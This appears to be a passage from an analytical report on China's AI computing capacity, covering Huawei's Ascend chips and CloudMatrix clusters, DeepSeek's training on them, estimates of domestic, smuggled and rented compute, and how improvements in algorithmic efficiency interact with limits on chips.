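### Huawei's larger clusters

Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, makes weaker chips but links them together well. Its Ascend 910C, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, does about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, three-quarters of an H100's speed and a third of a B200's. Huawei makes up for the lower speed by connecting many more chips.

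Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system, introduced in 2025, has 48 servers with eight 910C chips each. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes its three networks. The first is an ordinary network that connects the servers to the outside world. The second connects the chips and can extend to other CloudMatrix systems. The third is much faster and joins all 384 chips as if they were in a single server. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calls the design "fully peer-to-peer", meaning that chips can exchange data directly. The system fills sixteen racks, which are too far apart for copper cables at these speeds, so Huawei uses thousands of optical links. Nvidia's 72-chip racks are compact enough for copper.

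The table compares the fast links in each system, using the makers' specifications. Its last column divides each chip's arithmetic speed by its link speed. A chip with a higher number is more likely to sit idle waiting for data.

| System | Chips sharing fast links | 16-bit speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Link per chip, each way (GB/s) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 989 | 450 | 2,200 |
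| H800 server | 8 | 989 | 200 | 4,950 |
| H20 server | 8 | 148 | 450 | 330 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2,500 | 900 | 2,800 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | about 750 | about 390 | about 1,900 |

By this measure, Huawei's links are better matched to its chips than Nvidia's are to the H100, and they connect 48 times as many chips. Huawei's full system does nearly 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with about 180 for the GB200 rack.

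The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for the Nvidia rack, and uses more than twice as much energy per operation. This makes a training run in China more expensive, but a country with plenty of electricity can afford it.

Huawei has announced larger systems of the same kind. The Atlas 950, which it planned for the end of 2026, would connect 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Each chip would do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half an H100's speed, and send about 1,000 GB/s each way, more than twice as much as an H100. US rules restrict the manufacture of fast chips and memory much more effectively than they restrict cables and switches, and Huawei has put its effort into the less restricted components.

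### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei has trained its own large models on this hardware. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its engineers trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture of experts on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30 percent utilization. They chose the model's shape by simulating how candidates would run. Wide layers did best because the Ascend clusters they used had high computing speed relative to their link and memory speeds, and a wider layer does more arithmetic for each byte moved.

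*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller model whose developers raised utilization by 35 percent over their starting point. They split layers across eight chips and spread the experts over two, whereas DeepSeek left its layers whole and spread the experts over 64. A developer that moves from Nvidia to Huawei may therefore have to reorganize the whole training run as well as rewrite its software.

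Outside Huawei, training on its Ascend chips had a poor record in 2025. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips, but that the company couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers at its offices. The reported problems included unstable chips, slow links between chips and inferior software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

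*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two versions of the model that eventually followed, which was released as a preview in April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's compute. The smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24. Huawei said its chips were used for part of Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. Quartz (2026) reports that it is not known how DeepSeek divided the training between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. "Part" could mean most of the pre-training or a short stage near the end, so it is still unclear whether Ascend chips can handle a large training run from start to finish.

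The evidence for post-training is better. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all of V4-Pro's parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were still struggling with training, which is harder.

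*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes that struggle in detail. The team trained V4-Pro further on a CloudMatrix384 to make it better at planning problems such as scheduling and transport. With the published recipe, utilization was only 11.7 percent, and communication took 52 percent of the chips' running time. But the exchange of tokens among experts, DeepSeek's main difficulty with V3, accounted for less than 8 percent because Huawei's links are fast. Most of the remaining communication came from pooling results within layers and between copies of the model, and from passing data along the pipeline.

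V4 saves work by comparing each token with only a selection of earlier text, but this left the Ascend chips' calculating units mostly idle while the chips fetched scattered data. The team divided the work among the chips differently, moved some of it to the servers' main processors and built an AI agent to tune the low-level code. These changes raised utilization to 34.2 percent, nearly three times the starting figure. With the same chips and links, better software therefore increased computing output about as much as tripling the number of chips would have.

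At that utilization, about 4,900 Ascend 910Cs, or thirteen CloudMatrix systems, could do as much arithmetic in 90 days as V4-Pro's pre-training required. Nobody has shown that they would sustain that utilization for that long. A post-training job is short and starts from a working model, while a pre-training run has to continue through months of chip failures and numerical errors.

Inference on Huawei's chips is now routine. According to the market research firm TrendForce, three generations of Ascend hardware could run both versions of DeepSeek's V4 as soon as they came out. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its newer V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, and said the chips already handled substantial live traffic. This is not evidence about training, because a copy of a model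 that answers users needs far fewer chips working together than training does, and can simply restart after a failure.

The next test is DeepSeek's V5, which the company plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Chinese press reports summarized in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

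On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several code libraries it relies on, which is part of the groundwork for training on Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to work mainly with Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. They describe the partnership as a trade, because Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They also found that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei puts the slower memory on the slower processors and sells these as weaker versions. This is a problem for training, where chips that share a layer can run only as fast as the slowest one.

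### What the limit on links did

DeepSeek reports that during training it assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to communication instead of arithmetic. If the other 112 do all the calculating, a run takes up to 132/112 = 1.18 times as many chip-hours as it would with all 132. An H100 cluster would need much of the same communication, because it also has fast links inside the server and a slower network outside, so the US rule accounts for only part of the 18 percent increase. DeepSeek's experience therefore puts k nearer to 1 than to the upper limit of 1.27 calculated earlier for a developer that kept tensor parallelism.

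The redesign also took skilled work. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code, partly in lower-level instructions than most programmers use on Nvidia's chips. But the company published much of that code, so other Chinese developers don't have to repeat the work.

By 2026 DeepSeek regarded link speed as something a designer could have too much of. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when a chip can hide the expert traffic behind its arithmetic. Each visit by a token to an expert takes 6hd FLOP and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. The chip can hide the traffic as long as its own ratio of arithmetic to link speed is no higher than

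6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOP per byte

for V4-Pro, whose experts are 3,072 wide. Every system in the table is below that limit, including the H800 server. DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this balance, since bandwidth beyond it brings diminishing returns. At 8-bit peak speed the H800's ratio doubles to 9,900 and exceeds the limit, but real training runs well below peak.

The rule is about throughput, but slow links do more harm when a model has to answer quickly. To write one token, V3 passes data through 61 layers in turn, and nearly all of them require an exchange among experts. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 50 GB/s network limits the model to 67 tokens per second for each user, even if the arithmetic takes no extra time. With the links in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. The difference also matters for training, because reinforcement learning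 depends on inference. But it comes from the lack of rack-scale systems, not from the cut that turned the H100 into the H800.

The limit on links between chips forced a partial redesign and somewhat reduced efficiency, but it did not prevent a training run of V3's size. We can't infer from V3 what would happen at the frontier, because Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute, and larger runs put more strain on every link.

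The number of chips held DeepSeek back far more. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. At the same efficiency, 16,384 chips would have done eight times as much training in the same 54 days.

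## Counting the computing power China can reach

Analysts estimate how much computing power China can use by adding up the chips it makes, those it has bought legally, those smuggled in and those its companies rent abroad. The numbers of smuggled and rented chips are very uncertain. DeepSeek trained V3 on about two thousand chips, but that figure is little help in estimating the national total because it covers only one company's cluster.

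### A common unit

These chips differ too much in strength for a simple count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI divides each chip's 8-bit speed by that of one H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, Huawei's new Ascend 950 as 0.5 and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format used for these figures, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead and gets 0.76.

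H100-equivalents don't account for memory, the links between chips, or software, so they can understate how useful a chip is for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory bandwidth, often the limit on inference, as 1.8 million H100s. The unit overstates Huawei's 910C. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which DeepSeek got about 60 percent of an H100's performance from a 910C, rather than the 76 percent the unit implies.

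### What limits production at home

Huawei makes nearly four-fifths of China's domestic AI computing power. Each of its Ascend chips needs logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), stacks of memory, and a package that joins them.

Logic dies were the first bottleneck. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei relied largely on a stock of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of US controls. Meanwhile SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, expanded, and Patel and colleagues forecast that its most advanced lines would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the dies used in Huawei's two-die 910C chip. Even if only 20 percent of them worked, a third of that capacity would supply 1.9 million such chips a year, which is more than Huawei will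 probably make in 2026.

SMIC's manufacturing now limits the quality of its chips more than their number. The company can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits how many AI chips China can make. Huawei's 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks. China acquired 13 million stacks before the US restriction took full effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026.

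Chinese factories can't yet replace imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the Patel study, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes about five months, so most of the 2026 expansion will reach customers in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller company, can supply enough HBM for only 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

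Huawei has adapted by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR uses slower memory, probably close to the kind in phones and laptops, and has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. The 950PR is better suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than to writing the answer, which takes a lot of memory traffic.

Packaging comes last, and a failure there wastes good dies and memory as well. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. Flaws in the silicon matter too, because a larger die is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall evenly across a wafer,

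yield = e^(−flaws per mm² × die area in mm²)

where yield is the share of dies without a flaw. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same density of flaws, dies of the 910C's size (665 square millimeters) would have a yield of 18 percent, and dies of the 950's size (400 square millimeters) 35 percent. That probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. The example may be too pessimistic for large dies, since designers can often switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50 percent for SMIC, compared with 90 percent for TSMC on similar technology.

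Buyers in China want more chips than Huawei can make, so in September 2026 the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei's aggregate computing power would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These estimates assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered very generous to Huawei. With half as many chips, Huawei would have under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

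So far, the generous assumptions have been closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, though some were the weaker 910B, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, just under 4 percent of the 23 million for Nvidia's. Epoch AI's range goes no higher than 6 percent. So McGuire's share for 2026 holds up, even though he overestimated the output of both companies.

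In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast only about 300,000 Ascends for 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure. The two estimates nearly agree on Chinese HBM, which Patel and colleagues thought would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but they differ on other memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, assumed no smuggling, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI counts 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 with memory left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026.

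IFP gives the lowest estimate for 2026. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's range for Huawei, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, and compares it with 6.89 million for the United States. The Huawei range converts to roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM equal about 120,000 H100s, so an analyst who counted little else would get a total near the bottom of IFP's range.

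The comparison also depends on the number format. A B300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic, but almost seven times as fast in 4-bit.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. Those would be worth about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output but only a sixth of Nvidia's. The HBM shortage therefore greatly reduces Huawei's output, but ending it wouldn't allow the company to match Nvidia.

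Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. In 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 times. Chinese memory makers could therefore close most of the memory gap while Huawei, because its chips are weaker, still produced about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

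### Chips from abroad

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, puts them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 accounts for nearly half, the H800 for a quarter, and A100s bought before the controls for an eighth.

Nvidia's licensed sales in autumn 2026 added little to the computing power China can reach. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s before it stopped shipping, or 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, and some of those may still be waiting in Hong Kong. McGuire had considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, which would have provided about as much computing power as China could reach from all sources at the end of 2025.

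Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for the chips that entered China in violation of the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025 and most of the rest in 2024. The figure combines an estimate of 530,000, based on chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, with one of 700,000, based on the number and size of sellers in China.

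Public allegations cover about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for most of that:

- The US Justice Department charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of it reached China.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI puts the difference at 111,000 H100-equivalents but allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

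A plea deal in a much smaller case covers 1,776 H100s. Most of the other allegations are unproven.

The largest uncertainty is how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases represent about a quarter of the total but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, which alone allows an eightfold difference in the total. ChinaTalk's lower estimate, 452,000, was also sensitive to individual cases. News of the Supermicro charges raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

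Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference represents servers with the same computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The discrepancy could have innocent causes, but it is consistent with large illegal imports.

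Renting may be the largest source. ChinaTalk's central estimate is just over one million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It combines known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance uses and Oracle runs. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a similar South China Morning Post figure of about one million in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

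The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, despite doubts raised in a ChinaTalk article. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, and the developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle, as a reader of the article pointed out.

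### The national total

The table adds up these sources in millions of H100-equivalents. The 2025 figures come from ChinaTalk, except those for diverted chips, which come from Epoch AI.

| Source | End of 2025: low | Middle | High | End of 2026: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Bought legally | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
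| Diverted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Rented abroad | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Share of world compute | 9% | 15% | 25% | 4% | 9% | 16% |
| Compared with US compute | 13% | 21% | 35% | 6% | 13% | 22% |

Stockpiled dies and memory have no row of their own because they are already inside the Ascends that Huawei made with them.

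The 2026 columns are rougher estimates. For domestic chips, the low figure adds the bottom of IFP's range for Huawei, the middle figure adds Epoch AI's estimate, and the high figure adds 6 percent of Nvidia's output. All three assume that Huawei still makes 80 percent of the Chinese total. Nobody has published an estimate of illegal imports in 2026, so that row assumes the same amount as in 2025, although recent prosecutions may have reduced it. The rented row stays the same because the October press figure is again about one million.

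World compute at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, counting all the chips that the leading designers had sold. (The 16 million mentioned earlier covers only chips in operation.) Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's database of chip imports, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China.

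That 10 percent matches the table. The middle total for 2025 is 2.0 million without rented chips, which are in other countries, and the world total is 20 million. A Chinese government figure is also close. The same reader of ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, was about 2.8 million, nearly the same as the count of chips. The total is still imprecise, because these checks share some data and ChinaTalk says its figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten.

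The low and high totals are more extreme than they look, because each puts every source at the same end of its range. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, runs almost exactly from the sum of its low figures to the sum of its high ones. If the errors in those figures are independent, the 90 percent range should be narrower.

Even in the middle case, China's total grows by half in 2026 while its share of world compute falls from 15 to 9 percent. Part of this decline comes from holding rented compute constant. Chips inside China fall from 10 to 7 percent of world compute. The US advantage is about ten to one if only those chips count as China's, or eight to one if its rented chips count too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the advantage at nine to one.

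China looks closer to the United States when measured by data center capacity than by AI chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That is 43 percent of the American figure, but many of the Chinese data centers run ordinary servers, and Chinese AI chips need more power for the same work. China has much more space and electricity for AI chips than its supply of chips can use.

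### National totals and single clusters

A training run uses only the chips that one developer can reserve for months and connect with fast enough links, so the country's largest single site is a better guide than its national total to how large a run can be.

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity, starting from satellite images. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on each building, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They ruled out the northern part because it has too little cooling for AI servers. Moving fans and condensed water vapor helped them tell which other buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips would have been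 available to fill each one.

By this estimate, Horinger's three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2 by Cottier and Bye's comparison, or 5 percent if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a fourth building should raise Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December, and a fifth should raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. In a broad search of Chinese sites, Epoch AI found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

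Horinger is still large enough for a serious training run. At the 34 percent utilization that the Shenzhen team reached on Ascend chips, the site could do 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It would need about seven months to match the computing used to train Grok 4, but only four days to match the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But Horinger probably serves many customers, and nobody has shown that a hundred thousand Ascends can work together on one model for months.

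A developer could train a model across several sites using methods like DiLoCo. If training across eight sites wastes a third of the compute, as in the tests that Epoch AI cited, then eight sites of Horinger's size would do about five times as much useful training as one. China doesn't yet appear to have eight, and it would also have to persuade their owners to stop using the chips for anything else. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the domestic supply and that inference uses a substantial part of it. For inference and research experiments, the national total is the better measure.

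### What the November 2026 rule could remove

The new US rule targets the rented part of the total. It lets each data center provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a license. If Chinese customers rented that much at each of a hundred unrelated sites, they would keep 76,000 H100-equivalents. So if BIS refused every license and every operator complied, they would lose about 0.95 million of the one million H100-equivalents they now rent, or a fifth of the middle total for the end of 2026. With ChinaTalk's low and high figures for renting, the loss would be between 0.5 and 1.7 million.

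The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant some licenses and the exemption for recommendation systems could cover much of what ByteDance and the online shops rent. If half the capacity stayed available, the rule would remove about a tenth of China's total.

The rule could have a larger effect on growth. The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 was made before the rule, which could keep up to 1.8 million more out of China's reach, twice what Huawei will make in 2026. Training might also suffer more than the totals indicate because, according to ChinaTalk, the projects in Southeast Asia contain leading-edge chips, which are much more powerful than those China makes or can buy legally.

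## Allowing for progress that needs few chips: better methods, open models and distillation

A rival that is short of chips can still get more out of the ones it has by finding better training methods, copying what other developers publish, or training its model on a stronger model's answers. But these approaches narrow the gap only if they help the rival more than the leader, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

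### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the old result with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it can do with 1,000 chips what used to take 3,000. Better training data has the same effect, and most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, dating from 2012 to 2023, to estimate how fast methods improved. It fits a scaling law in which the same parameters and training data achieve more in later years. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year (2^(12/8)). Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over those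 years than better methods did.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given score falls. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models to separate the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess that also covers post-training.

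| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

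(Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, which works out to 3.5-fold a year.)

The highest figures depend heavily on which models the analyst compares. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that if this were a trend, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. A commenter on the forum version of the MIRI essay objected similarly to the 60-fold figure, which depends on models like Grok 3 that used a lot of compute for what they could do. A rival can match an inefficient leader with much less compute, but it can't rely on the leader being inefficient.

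The statistical models have a different weakness. They assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Still, estimates from several approaches show that the compute needed falls severalfold a year. The range of two to six from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited at the start, is a cautious reading of this evidence.

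### Gains that appear only at scale

At the rate Ho and colleagues found, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

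They then repeated the main comparisons at several model sizes. Most improvements seemed to give the same gain at every size. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an exception. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

The gain grows because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply. If the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute, then

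gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

which rises with compute whenever q is larger than p. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 352 from the Transformer. They add a factor of 3.7 from dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and 2.6 from other improvements. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 3,400. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20.

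So a developer with less compute gains less from the same ideas. Between those two points, every tenfold reduction in compute makes the gain about 2.3 times smaller. The penalty for Chinese developers is moderate, because their largest runs still use perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth as much compute as the leader's.

More seriously, a rival's developers already have most of the efficiency gains from better methods. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. If past efficiency growth came mainly from using a few old inventions at larger scale, a rival whose compute stayed flat would see little further growth.

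*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to exploit them. If A is 10, a leader with T = 10 scores 100 and a rival with T = 1 scores 1. The rival would gain nothing from a better algorithm until it had more chips.

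The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. They didn't run experiments on data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the recent progress, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, developers who are short of chips might find methods suited to less compute.

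### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency, whether from better methods or cheaper chips. The access effect makes a given capability cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, build a better model with the same budget.

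The rival therefore keeps reaching capabilities the leader had earlier, while the leader moves on to new ones. The leader loses its advantage only when further improvement stops being useful. Computers could read more than 99 percent of handwritten digits correctly by the early 2000s, so extra compute has been of little use for that task since. But where competitors seek shares of a fixed reward, as in financial trading, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

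Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the top models at either end of their data, while shared methods gave a 7.5-fold gain. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside guess, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but compute remained the main factor when they left such guesses out. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

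Together, the two effects mean that limiting China's compute might preserve an American lead but can't keep any one capability out of China's reach for long.

### Open models and published methods

Chip controls don't stop anyone from reading a paper or downloading a model. Downloading a model saves the most compute, because the user gets the result of an entire pre-training run. The Shenzhen team that adjusted DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 1,000 Huawei chips would have needed more than a year to pre-train it on the same chips, even at the best efficiency reported for that hardware.

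However, the leading American developers don't publish the parameters of their best models, and Meta, which used to publish them, has been moving toward closed models. Many of the developers that still publish strong models are Chinese. Open models therefore help Chinese companies mainly by letting them build on one another's training runs, and American companies can download the same models.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or work out a competitor's method from what it has made public. An academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.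 SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer makes an advance, others reverse-engineer it and close the gap, and the next advance reopens it.

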